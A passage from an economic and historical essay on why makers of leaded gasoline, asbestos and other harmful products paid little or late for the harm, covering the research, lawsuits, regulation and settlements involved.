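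At the 1925 conference Kehoe had promised that Ethyl would stop selling the fuel if anyone showed "an actual hazard", but he said it should not be discarded "on the basis of opinion". His position was defensible, because nobody can prove that a substance is perfectly safe, and a ban would have had real drawbacks. But it let Ethyl go on selling until someone proved harm, and nearly all the money for finding such proof came from Ethyl and its partners. Nriagu argues that this arrangement protected the company either way, because the company was right if the fuel was harmless, and proof would take decades if it was harmful.

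Cigarette companies had to keep publicly disputing a large body of independent research, but the lead industry faced much less of it. As late as 1966, Kehoe told a Senate committee, probably correctly, that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

### Why drivers had no reason to switch

Imagine a city of a million people, half of whom drive. Leaded fuel is worth $25 a year to each driver, and the lead from each car does $250 of harm a year, spread evenly over the population. Each person then suffers

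500,000 × $250 ÷ 1,000,000 = $125

of harm a year, five times what the fuel is worth to a driver. Everyone would be better off if all the drivers switched. But a driver who switches alone gives up $25 and reduces the harm to herself by $250 ÷ 1,000,000, or a fortieth of a cent.

In the terms of the chainsaw example, her share s of the loss is one in a million, and switching is in her interest only if s is above one tenth. Learning the truth about lead would not change this. Unlike a smoker who learns the truth about cigarettes, she would have a reason to vote for a ban but keep buying the fuel until it passed. The numbers are invented, and real drivers bore somewhat more than an even share because lead settled near the roads where many of them lived, but s would still have been tiny.

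From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust but are ruined by lead. These cars needed unleaded gasoline, and carmakers gave them a narrow filler inlet that a leaded pump's nozzle did not fit. But unleaded cost 7 or 8 cents a gallon more in the early 1980s, so a driver who used 500 gallons a year could save $35 to $40 by buying leaded. Some drivers widened the inlet or used a funnel to get leaded gasoline into the tank.

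Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspectors around the country sampled cars' fuel tanks, looked for altered inlets and wiped tailpipes with paper that changes colour when it touches lead. Roughly 10 to 15 percent of the cars built for unleaded fuel showed signs of having used leaded. That was probably an underestimate, because drivers could often refuse the inspection. A car runs about as well after leaded fuel ruins its catalytic converter, so these drivers noticed little, while other people breathed the lead and the pollutants that the converter should have removed. By then the health risk was well known, and these cars carried labels that said "unleaded fuel only".

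### Patterson and Needleman

The first serious challenge to Kehoe came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who had measured the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Lead from the air, the water and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built an extremely clean laboratory. In a 1965 article he used the amounts of lead in the natural environment to estimate how much people would carry without industry. He concluded that Americans had about 100 times that amount in their bodies, and that city air contained about 2,000 times the natural level of lead.

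City residents had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, or roughly 17 micrograms per decilitre. By Patterson's estimate, this was 100 times the natural level, and Kehoe's threshold for illness was less than five times the residents' level. Patterson had no direct evidence that this much lead made people ill, but he had shown that Kehoe had mistaken a common level for a natural one. He argued that harm probably increased gradually with exposure rather than starting at a threshold.

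Kehoe reviewed the article before publication and recommended printing it so that other scientists could demolish it. By Patterson's account, people from Ethyl offered him research money for results that would help their cause. He soon lost long-standing contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some Caltech trustees tried to have him fired. The National Academy of Sciences left Patterson off the panel on airborne lead that it assembled for the EPA around 1970. Kehoe was a consultant to the panel, and DuPont scientists wrote parts of the draft.

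To study how lead affected children, the psychiatrist and paediatrician Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston. They used teeth because these store lead for years, while a blood test shows mainly recent exposure. In 1979 they reported that 58 children with high lead levels had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for 100 children with low levels. The difference remained after they adjusted for parents' education, social class and other factors. Teachers, who did not know the lead levels, also reported more distraction and disorder among children with more lead in their teeth.

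A gap of 4.5 IQ points is invisible in one child but matters much more across a population. If IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3 percent of children score below 70. If the average drops by 4.5 points, that share rises to about 4.5 percent, nearly double.

The study was small, and the children had absorbed lead from paint as well as from gasoline. In the early 1980s a psychologist who worked with the lead industry challenged its methods. An EPA panel was unconvinced at first but accepted the findings after Needleman reanalysed his data. In 1991 he was accused of scientific misconduct, and Kovarik traces the idea for the investigation to a law firm that represented Ethyl. A hearing at the University of Pittsburgh cleared Needleman of misconduct but criticized how he had described his choice of children, so Kovarik is a little generous in saying that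 the inquiry vindicated his methods.

Later research supported his main result. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from infancy or early childhood. IQ fell by 3.9 points as blood lead rose from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by another 1.9 points as it rose from 10 to 20. The damage per microgram was greatest at the lowest levels, far below Kehoe's threshold.

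### How regulators removed the lead

The first step in phasing out leaded gasoline came mainly from efforts to cut other pollutants, not from concern about lead poisoning. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress required 90 percent cuts in three of those pollutants from new cars. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, decided that catalytic converters were the best way to comply. The converters would not work with lead, so the EPA required filling stations to supply unleaded fuel. Leaded sales would shrink slowly as old cars wore out.

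The EPA also wanted to cut the lead in fuel for older cars, to protect health. Two employees just out of training, Bridbord and Hanson, drafted most of the rule. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they recall that a lobbyist for an additive maker offered one of them a better-paid job, and that lawyers for the largest maker questioned the other under oath for two days. Much of the opposition was sincere. Many public health scientists thought lead paint was the main danger to children and feared that a campaign against gasoline would distract from it.

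The Natural Resources Defense Council went to court to force a decision, and the EPA issued the rule in December 1973. Ethyl sued, and a panel of judges threw the rule out in 1974, but the full appeals court restored it in March 1976 by five votes to four. The majority held that the Clean Air Act let the agency act on a serious risk without proof of actual harm, which reversed the burden of proof that Kehoe had set in 1925.

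Strong evidence came once the use of lead in gasoline began to decline. A national health survey found that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, closely tracking the amount of lead in gasoline. Companies had testified that lead from the air contributed a negligible share of people's exposure, a claim that was hard to test while nearly all gasoline contained lead.

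In 1982 the EPA considered relaxing its limits, but it ended up tightening them. Its economists, led by Joel Schwartz, estimated in 1985 what would happen if refiners cut lead from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded fuel to 0.1. Their figures for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, were:

| Effect | Value | Who gains or pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 | The public |
| Less medical care and extra teaching for children | 600 | The public |
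| Less damage from other pollutants | 222 | The public |
| Less car maintenance | 914 | Drivers |
| Better fuel economy | 187 | Drivers |
| Cost of refining | −608 | Refiners, then drivers |

The rule's benefits were about 13 times its cost. Three quarters of them came from lower blood pressure, based on new research that the EPA did not rely on when it issued the rule. Without those benefits, the total was still about three times the cost. The economists counted the damage to children's minds only as the cost of extra teaching.

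Lead corroded exhaust pipes and fouled spark plugs, and the economists thought that drivers would save more on repairs and fuel than cutting the lead would cost them. If so, many drivers who put leaded fuel in unleaded cars were losing money as well as poisoning their neighbours. They could see the price at the pump, but few would have connected their repair bills to lead.

The limit of 0.1 grams took effect in January 1986, and ten years later the law banned leaded fuel for road vehicles. Other countries took longer. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining producer of tetraethyl lead, pleaded guilty to bribery in Indonesia and Iraq, where it had been trying to protect its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

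This happened without a wave of lawsuits from the people who breathed the lead. A child who had lost four IQ points would not know it, and a blood test does not show which company made the lead. The lawsuits that mattered were about what the EPA could or must do. The makers paid very little for the damage.

### How much damage it did

The best-known American estimate comes from a 2022 paper by Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben. They calculated that childhood exposure to leaded gasoline had lowered the IQ of people alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. Those born in the late 1960s lost nearly 6 points each. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so they had to infer earlier exposure from gasoline sales, and it is difficult to separate lead exposure from gasoline from exposure through paint, pipes and food cans. Their figures are probably the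 right order of magnitude, but no more precise than that.

Estimates of deaths vary far more. Type Investigations (2000) cites a 1985 EPA estimate that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year. In 2018 Lanphear and colleagues attributed about 256,000 American deaths a year from heart and artery disease to lead. They counted lead from every source and included people with low blood lead levels. Their estimate assumes they fully adjusted for poverty, smoking and other differences between people with more and less lead in their blood. The United Nations Environment Programme says that ending leaded gasoline prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide, but that figure is extrapolated from a few well-studied countries.

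Some researchers also credit the removal of lead with much of the fall in crime since the early 1990s. In 2022, Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro pooled 24 studies of this link and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They estimated that lead explained between 7 and 28 percent of the fall in American homicides.

### Leaded fuel in aircraft

Small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel in 2026. A gallon contains about 2 grams of lead, close to the average for car gasoline at its 1973 peak. In 2023 the EPA formally found that this lead endangers public health, and said that these aircraft produced about 70 percent of the lead entering American air. They emit only a few hundred tons a year, but much of it falls near small airports.

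In 2024 Congress slowed the change by requiring airports that sold leaded fuel in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless an approved replacement becomes available sooner. The Federal Aviation Administration approved one unleaded fuel for nearly all piston aircraft in 2022, but some owners have reported damage to paint and seals. Pilots have good reason to be careful, because an engine that knocks badly can fail in flight. A poor substitute would harm the pilots themselves, whereas the lead mostly harms people who live near the airport.

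## Asbestos: when disease appears decades after exposure

Asbestos, like leaded gasoline, mostly harmed people who had no part in buying it. They were workers who handled material chosen by their employers or the employers' customers. The makers also benefited from a long delay between exposure and illness. A man who began installing insulation at 20 might feel well until he was 50, after working with many companies' products at dozens of sites. British factory inspectors published strong evidence in 1930 that asbestos dust scars the lungs, yet American consumption did not peak until 1973, at about 800,000 tons a year.

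Shipyards, refineries and builders wrapped asbestos around pipes and boilers, and manufacturers put it into brakes, cement and cloth. Customers wanted it because it was cheap and prevented fires.

### Three diseases

Cutting or mixing asbestos insulation fills the air with fibres, many of them too small to see. Some lodge deep in the lungs and stay there. The scarring they cause, called asbestosis, makes breathing steadily harder and can kill. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit case that opened the way for mass lawsuits, medical witnesses testified that the scarring can continue for decades after a worker's last exposure to the dust. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin lining around the lungs or abdomen.

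| Disease | Usual delay after first exposure | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | 10 to 25 years or more | None, though other dusts cause similar scarring |
| Lung cancer | 15 to 40 years | Smoking above all, also radon and air pollution |
| Mesothelioma | 20 to 50 years | Very few, such as radiation treatment |

A lung cancer caused by asbestos looks much like one caused by cigarettes, and many insulation workers smoked. In 1979 Cuyler Hammond, Irving Selikoff and Herbert Seidman compared about 12,000 insulation workers with 74,000 other men. These were the deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 men a year:

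| | Did not smoke | Smoked |
|---|---|---|
| Other men | 11 | 123 |
| Insulation workers | 58 | 602 |

Among smokers, insulation workers died of lung cancer at 4.9 times the rate of other men. By the formula from the Vioxx cases, (RR − 1)/RR, about 80 percent of the lung cancer deaths among insulation workers who smoked would not have happened without asbestos, and about 90 percent would not have happened without cigarettes. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because most of these men died from the combination, so asbestos and cigarette companies could each blame the other's product.

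Lung cancers are even harder to trace to asbestos in workers without asbestosis. In 2013 Steven Markowitz and colleagues estimated the risk of dying of lung cancer relative to men who neither smoked nor worked with asbestos. The risk was 10.3 times as high for smokers who had not worked with asbestos, and 14.4 times as high for smokers who had but did not have asbestosis. On those figures, asbestos accounts for about 28 percent of the lung cancers in the last group. A court that required a probability above 50 percent that asbestos caused the cancer would therefore reject all their claims.

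Mesothelioma hardly ever occurs without asbestos exposure. Perhaps one or two people in a million would develop it each year if nobody breathed the fibres, whereas the rate among insulation workers was hundreds of times higher. A disease so closely tied to one cause is called a signature disease.

Doctors took a long time to link mesothelioma to asbestos. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases from South Africa, most of them from an asbestos-mining district. All but one of the patients had probably been exposed to the local blue asbestos, some only by living near the mines as children. Mesothelioma is the easiest of the three diseases to trace to asbestos, but it is also the slowest to appear, so it was of little use as an early warning. A diagnosis also does not show whose asbestos a worker breathed.

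### What doctors and executives knew

In 1928 the British government asked Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, to find out whether asbestos textile workers were falling ill. He examined 363 of them, and about a quarter had scarred lungs. He found no scarring in those with less than four years in the industry, but found it in well over half of those with twenty years or more. His report, written with the engineer Charles Price, came out in 1930. Parliament soon required asbestos factories to control dust in their worst processes, but the rules did little for the men who installed asbestos insulation elsewhere.

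American companies followed this research. In 1933 Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, settled eleven workers' lawsuits on condition that their lawyer bring no more cases against it. Two years later the editor of the trade magazine *Asbestos* asked Sumner Simpson, the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, whether she could publish an article on asbestosis. She had previously kept the subject out of the magazine at the industry's request. Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Brown agreed that their interests were "best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity". He added that any article should use American rather than English data.

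Medical journals had been describing asbestosis since the 1920s, so the two men could not keep it secret from doctors, but they could influence what customers and workers read about it. In 1936 their companies and several others began paying for animal experiments at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, on terms that let the sponsors decide whether to publish the results. In 1943 the laboratory's director, Leroy Gardner, told the sponsors that lung tumours had developed in most of a small group of mice that had breathed asbestos. He recognized that the experiment was flawed and wanted to do a better one, but he died in 1946. His colleagues published a report in 1951 and left out the tumours because the companies insisted on it.

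Because the disease developed slowly, companies could also keep it from the people who had it. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Johns-Manville doctor, reported on workers who felt healthy but whose X-rays showed early asbestosis. He recommended that "nothing should be said" to them while they remained well, since the disease was incurable and knowing about it might make them too worried to do useful work. But if they had known, they could also have moved to jobs without dust.

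### A reassuring survey

Some of the reassurance came from honest researchers who examined workers too soon. In 1945 Walter Fleischer, Philip Drinker and two colleagues published a survey of 1,074 men who insulated pipes on naval vessels. They found three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was "relatively safe". As the Fifth Circuit later pointed out, 95 percent of the men had been in the trade for less than ten years, too short for the disease to show in most people.

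Without the recent recruits, only about 54 men remain, and three cases among 54 is nearly 6 percent. The shipyards had hired so many people for the war that the newcomers hid the rate among experienced workers. The same thing can happen in any fast-growing industry. If a harm takes twenty years to appear and most of the workforce joined in the past five, a survey will find most workers healthy even if the work eventually disables everyone who does it. Fleischer and his colleagues warned that they would have found more disease if the men had worked steadily in heavy dust, but readers could easily remember only the conclusion.

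Richard Doll, who had helped link smoking to lung cancer, avoided this problem by studying only men with long exposure. In 1955 he reported on 113 men who had worked for at least twenty years in the dusty areas of a British asbestos factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, against 0.8 expected from national death rates. The company that owned the factory tried to stop him from publishing. Doll also found signs that the danger had fallen since the dust rules of the early 1930s. That was probably true of the factory, but it meant manufacturers could attribute each new case to old conditions, and it would take another twenty years to find out whether the new conditions were safe.

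Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, studied insulation installers with Jacob Churg and Hammond. They used union membership records, which showed when each man had entered the trade. They followed the 632 men who had joined before 1943 through the end of 1962, whether or not they were still working. This let them count workers who had left because of illness, whom a survey of current employees would miss.

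They published the results in 1964. By then 255 of the men had died. Forty-five had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with 6.6 expected, and 12 had died of asbestosis. There were also four mesotheliomas. The study covered roughly 10,000 person-years, so the background rate of one or two cases per million people a year would produce about 0.01 to 0.02 cases. The four cases were at least 200 times that number, which made them much stronger evidence than four cases in a small group would normally be.

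In a separate study, Selikoff and his colleagues X-rayed more than 1,000 insulation workers. Of the 392 who had started at least twenty years earlier, 339 had signs of asbestosis. These men did much the same work as the pipe coverers in the 1945 survey.

### What a distant penalty is worth

The long delay also reduced what a manufacturer stood to lose. Suppose that a company's dust will lead to $100 million of damages in thirty years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, that debt is worth

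$100 million ÷ 1.08³⁰ ≈ $9.9 million

today. If the company has only an even chance of surviving that long, it is worth about $5 million to its owners. An even chance of surviving thirty years is the same as a 2.3 percent risk of failure each year, so it works like raising the discount rate from 8 to about 10.5 percent. If only one injured worker in five ever wins damages, the figure drops to $1 million. In the terms of the chainsaw example, the maker bears a share of about one hundredth of the eventual loss. It would therefore turn down ventilation equipment that cost $2 million and prevented all of the harm.

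Discounting alone does not leave victims uncompensated, because a company that invested $9.9 million today at 8 percent would have the full $100 million when it needed to pay. But few companies save for debts that nobody has yet claimed. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) shows that if damages could bankrupt a firm, it serves its shareholders best by paying out spare cash as dividends immediately, because any cash it keeps may go to victims.

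A manager has even less at stake. If she expects to leave in five years and her pay depends on profits, spending on ventilation lowers her income now, while her successors will face the lawsuits. Lawyers for sick workers did not obtain the letters between Simpson and Brown until 1977, long after Simpson had died.

The law often set deadlines that suited accidents better than slow diseases. Injured people usually have two or three years to sue, and some courts counted from the date of exposure. In New York, until legislators changed the rule in 1986, a worker who stopped handling asbestos in 1950 and fell ill in 1975 had lost his right to sue more than twenty years before he became ill. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), describe a similar problem when a company closes down. Its former shareholders commonly remain liable for its debts,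 up to the amount they received, for only three to five years. If a company's products cause a disease that takes thirty years to appear, the company can close and distribute its assets, and nearly all its victims will fall ill too late to claim them.

### Workers bore the harm

Shipyards, oil refineries and contractors bought the insulation. They could compare its price and how well it held heat, but their employees breathed the dust. In theory, these customers should still have paid for the danger through higher wages, because informed workers would have demanded more money to use a deadly material.

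The 1964 study gives an idea of how much more. Lung cancer and asbestosis alone killed about 50 more of the 632 men than expected, or roughly one extra death a year for every 200 men. American regulators, relying mostly on studies of how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs, now value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At that value, about $50,000 a year would compensate each man for the risk. A new recruit would have asked for less, because most of the danger lay decades ahead, but few employers could have paid anything close to $50,000. They would have looked for another insulating material or paid for ventilation instead.

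Workers did not know how dangerous asbestos dust was. Clarence Borel, who installed insulation in Texas from 1936 to 1969, testified that he used to blow the dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He and his colleagues sometimes discussed whether the dust could make them ill, and the usual answer was that it dissolved when it reached the lungs. "If I had known I would have gotten out of it," he said.

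Workers' compensation weakened the incentive further. Under these state laws, an employer pays limited benefits for injuries at work whether or not it was at fault, and in exchange its employees generally cannot sue it. This works fairly well for sudden injuries, such as a crushed hand, but for diseases that develop slowly the benefits were often small, and many claims failed because the worker had missed a deadline or could not prove where he became ill.

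Regulation's *Manville and Product Liability* (1982) explains how differently the law treated two groups of workers harmed by Johns-Manville. People who installed the company's insulation for other employers could sue it as the supplier and seek full damages, including for pain and suffering. People who worked in its own factories could claim only workers' compensation, although the company had far more control over the air they breathed. In 1980 the California Supreme Court made a narrow exception, allowing an employee to sue Johns-Manville if it had concealed his illness from him and so made it worse.

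### *Borel v. Fibreboard*

Borel could not sue his employers, so in 1969 he sued the companies that made the insulation. He died the next year, after surgeons had removed one of his lungs, and the case continued without him. The jury found both the makers and Borel negligent, and under Texas law his own negligence defeated his negligence claim.

Borel's lawyer also relied on strict liability, a rule under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries from an unreasonably dangerous product even if the manufacturer was careful. Borel's own carelessness would defeat this claim only if he had understood the danger and accepted it anyway. He knew the dust was bad for him but not that it could kill him. The jury put his losses at about $79,000, and in September 1973 the appeals court upheld the verdict.

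Three parts of the ruling helped other workers with slow diseases. The judges held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must test its products, so a company could not escape liability by avoiding research. They also held that the time limit for suing did not start until the disease became apparent. Borel's own doctors considered it impossible to tell which company's fibres had made him ill, but the judges let the jury hold each maker responsible for the whole loss because every exposure had probably contributed to it.

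The companies cited the 1945 shipyard survey, which had found the work relatively safe, but the court observed that medical journals had described the dangers of asbestos for decades. In 1964 Johns-Manville had put a warning on some products that inhaling asbestos in excessive quantities over long periods might be harmful. The judges thought this gave workers no idea that they might die. The warning also came too late to protect Borel from the dust he had been breathing since 1936.

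Tens of thousands of workers sued after Borel did, and Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. Smokers who sued cigarette makers kept losing during this period. Asbestos workers had stronger cases because their diseases could be clearly traced to the product, and the makers could not plausibly argue that workers had chosen a danger nobody had explained to them.

### Did hazardous work move to small firms?

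When courts made liability for slow diseases a real threat, they also gave companies a reason to avoid that liability. A large manufacturer could close its most dangerous department and buy the same part from a small supplier. If the supplier's workers fell ill twenty years later, the supplier might have no money to compensate them or no longer exist.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) used regressions to test whether the number of small firms grew faster in more hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980. They chose this period because liability law changed sharply in the early 1970s, and they measured hazard by how often workers in each industry were in contact with known or suspected carcinogens. They found a strong link between hazard and the entry of small firms. Later writers usually quote their estimate that the wish to avoid liability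 increased the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20 percent.

In one such transfer, in 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Dust soon covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), the government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid.

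The link that Ringleb and Wiggins found has other possible explanations. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows that higher liability can bring in new firms even if all of them can pay their victims in full. If expected damages rise steeply as a firm grows, the cheapest firm size shrinks and more firms share the market. An increase in the number of firms therefore does not prove that any were avoiding liability. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the data do not distinguish independent small firms from subsidiaries created by large companies. They also reject the conclusion that liability is a poor way to control such hazards, and suggest making shareholders pay what their companies cannot.

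Van ’t Veld and colleagues offer a third explanation, which doesn't depend on large companies spinning anything off. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a serious accident doesn't have to cover the full cost of accidents in its prices, so it can undercut a larger rival that does. But they also show that liability gives large firms the advantage if they are sufficiently better at preventing accidents.

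Other studies support part of the original argument. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, found that companies facing the same threat of lawsuits over hazardous materials did less of their production in-house. That is closer to direct evidence than a count of new firms, though Ringleb worked on both studies. Alberini and Austin compared toxic spills between 1987 and 1995 in US states with different liability rules, and found patterns consistent with riskier work moving to small firms. A later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, more cautiously suggests that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes without necessarily becoming more numerous.

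The best evidence that limited assets affect safety comes from a different industry. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes a study by Judson Boomhower of a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas drillers buy insurance for damage they could not pay for. Boomhower found that about 6 percent of producers left the market immediately, most of them small and many with poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. Ringleb and Wiggins were probably right about the incentive, but their figure of 20 percent is much less certain.

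### Deaths half a century later

Nicholson, Perkel and Selikoff (1982) estimated that 27.5 million Americans may have worked with asbestos between 1940 and 1979. They based this on data about industries and job turnover because no one had recorded who breathed the dust or how much. They projected that cancer deaths from asbestos would rise from about 8,200 a year to 9,700 in 2000 and remain substantial for another thirty years, even if all exposure stopped, because most of the people who would die had already been exposed.

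Mesothelioma still kills about 2,500 Americans a year. The EPA links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, most of them from lung cancer. Researchers can count mesothelioma deaths fairly directly, but they estimate lung cancer deaths with a model, partly by using mesothelioma rates to infer how much asbestos a population once breathed. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide to exposure to asbestos at work.

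The EPA tried to ban most uses of asbestos in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. The judges held, among other things, that the agency had not shown it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. They also criticized it for discounting future benefits from the time of exposure instead of from when people would fall ill. Discounting from the later date lowers the present value of each life saved, so the delay between exposure and disease, which had protected asbestos companies from lawsuits, also made it harder to justify regulating them.

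Congress removed the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind still imported into the United States. Chlorine plants were the main users. The rule ended their imports of the raw mineral almost at once but gave them five to twelve years to replace equipment that contained it. In June 2025 the agency told a court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later.

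The ban leaves in place the asbestos already in buildings, ships and pipes. About 1.3 million Americans in construction and building maintenance may still come into contact with it at work, and any mesotheliomas caused by exposure in 2026 will mostly appear between 2046 and 2076.

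## What the makers paid once the harm was known, and who bore the cost

The makers of all five products eventually lost money, or at least sales, but the size of their losses had little to do with the amount of harm.

| Product | Strong evidence | Penalty began | Trigger | What the makers lost | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1930 | 1973 | Ruling in Clarence Borel's lawsuit | About $70 billion by 2002, including insurers' losses; Manville and more than 70 other companies bankrupt | More than 40,000 American deaths a year |
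| Cigarettes | 1950 | 1997–98 | Lawsuits by American states | About $246 billion over 25 years, mostly recovered from smokers | About 480,000 American deaths a year |
| Leaded gasoline | 1924 for workers, 1979 for children | 1975 | Rules on car exhaust | Sales, gradually; almost no damages | 824 million IQ points among Americans alive in 2015 |
| Vioxx | 2000 | 2004 | A clinical trial | $26.8 billion of share value in a day; $6.6 billion in settlements | 17,000 to 111,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and other clots in the United States |
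| 737 MAX | 2016 | 2019 | The second crash | Almost $27 billion of share value in two days; at least $18.6 billion in costs | 346 deaths |

The date for strong evidence is the first year when someone who knew all the evidence at the time, including the maker's private records, would probably have judged the product seriously dangerous. For asbestos that is the year of the British factory inspectors' report, for cigarettes the year of the first large studies of lung cancer patients, and for Vioxx the year of the VIGOR trial. For the Boeing 737 MAX it is 2016, when Boeing extended MCAS, the plane's hidden control software, to low speeds and already had a simulator test showing how slowly a pilot might react. One could argue for 2012, the year of that test.

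Leaded gasoline has two dates because the 1924 deaths involved only the pure additive, and evidence that ordinary exposure harmed children was weak until Herbert Needleman's 1979 study of baby teeth. Regulators had begun removing the lead before 1979, so they acted early if we count from the later date.

I date the penalty from the makers' first large and lasting loss. The date is least clear for cigarettes, because sales per adult had been falling since the 1970s. I chose the first settlements with the states because the companies had paid almost nothing for the harm before then.

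### Merck

Merck's shares fell nearly 27 percent on the day it withdrew Vioxx, and patients and shareholders soon sued. At first Merck fought every injury case separately. In August 2005 a Texas jury awarded $253 million to the widow of a man who had died after taking the drug for some months, but state law capped the award at about a tenth of that, and an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Merck won most of the cases that reached a jury.

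In November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle the claims of about 47,000 Vioxx plaintiffs, or roughly $100,000 each before lawyers' fees. To qualify, patients had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 Vioxx pills, and had used the drug within two weeks of the illness. They did not have to prove that the drug had more likely than not caused the illness, which few could have done. Some analysts had feared a legal bill of $25 billion or more.

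Merck paid another $950 million in 2011, when it pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. In 2016 it agreed to pay $830 million to settle a lawsuit by shareholders who said it had misled them. The company paid that settlement, so the cost fell on whoever owned its shares in 2016. Investors who had sold before the 2004 withdrawal kept any gains from the drug's success.

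### Boeing

Boeing's shares fell 11 percent in the two trading days after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, erasing almost $27 billion in market value (Katz, Jasper and Johnsson, 2019, *Boeing Stock Tumbles 11% in Biggest Two-Day Drop in a Decade*). The grounding cost Boeing more than any court case did. By January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at $18.6 billion, which according to FlightGlobal consisted of $8.3 billion in concessions to airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for stopping and slowly restarting the factory.

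Boeing lost $636 million in 2019, its first annual loss since 1997, according to CBS News' *Boeing posts first annual loss since 1997 as 737 Max costs rise*. Its larger losses in 2020 are a poor measure of the penalty because Boeing (2021) blamed that year's results on the pandemic as well as the 737 Max grounding, and took a $6.5 billion charge on a different aircraft, the 777X.

The criminal case produced much smaller sums. Only $243.6 million of the $2.5 billion settlement in 2021 was a fine, which the Justice Department based on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain is a weak deterrent unless a company is certain to be caught, because a company with a one-in-two chance of being caught would still keep half the gain on average.

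In May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After a change of administration, prosecutors dropped the demand for a guilty plea and offered a new deal worth $1.1 billion. According to Insurance Journal, it consisted of a second fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families, and $455 million that Boeing would spend on its own safety, quality and compliance programmes. The deal counted this last sum as part of the penalty, although Boeing arguably needed to spend that money anyway.

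O'Connor had called Boeing's offence possibly "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". In November 2025 he dismissed the charge because he believed the law left him no choice, although he thought the deal failed to secure the necessary accountability. Prosecutors argued that a trial might have ended in acquittal. The families disagreed about the deal. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports a Boeing lawyer's statement that more than 60 had supported it. Dozens of others asked the appeals court to reopen the case.

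In March 2026 the Fifth Circuit refused, leaving the new deal in place. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families adequately about the deal, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the case served the public.

Civil lawsuits brought individual families far more. Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash and settled most claims on confidential terms, sometimes just before trial, as it did in January 2026 with a Canadian man who lost his parents and sister. Chicago juries awarded $28.45 million to the family of an Indian passenger in November 2025 and nearly $50 million to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo in 2026, according to Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter’s Death in Boeing Crash*. In August 2026 another jury awarded $29 million to the family of an Irish-born United Nations employee, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M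 damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026).

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019. He left with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

### Asbestos companies and their insurers

Manville faced about 16,500 lawsuits when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. Its assets exceeded its recorded debts by about $1.1 billion, but it expected future claims to cost some $2 billion. When it emerged in 1988, it gave cash, bonds and most of its shares to a trust for people harmed by its products. This left the victims in effect owning the company and the old shareholders with very little.

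By 1990 the trust was running out of cash, because claims had arrived much faster than its planners expected. Since 1995 it has paid only a fraction of each claim's agreed value, 10 percent at first and between 5 and 7.5 percent for most of the time since 2001. It values a typical mesothelioma claim at $350,000, so at 5 percent a victim receives $17,500. The trust pays so little because it must keep money for people who have not yet fallen ill.

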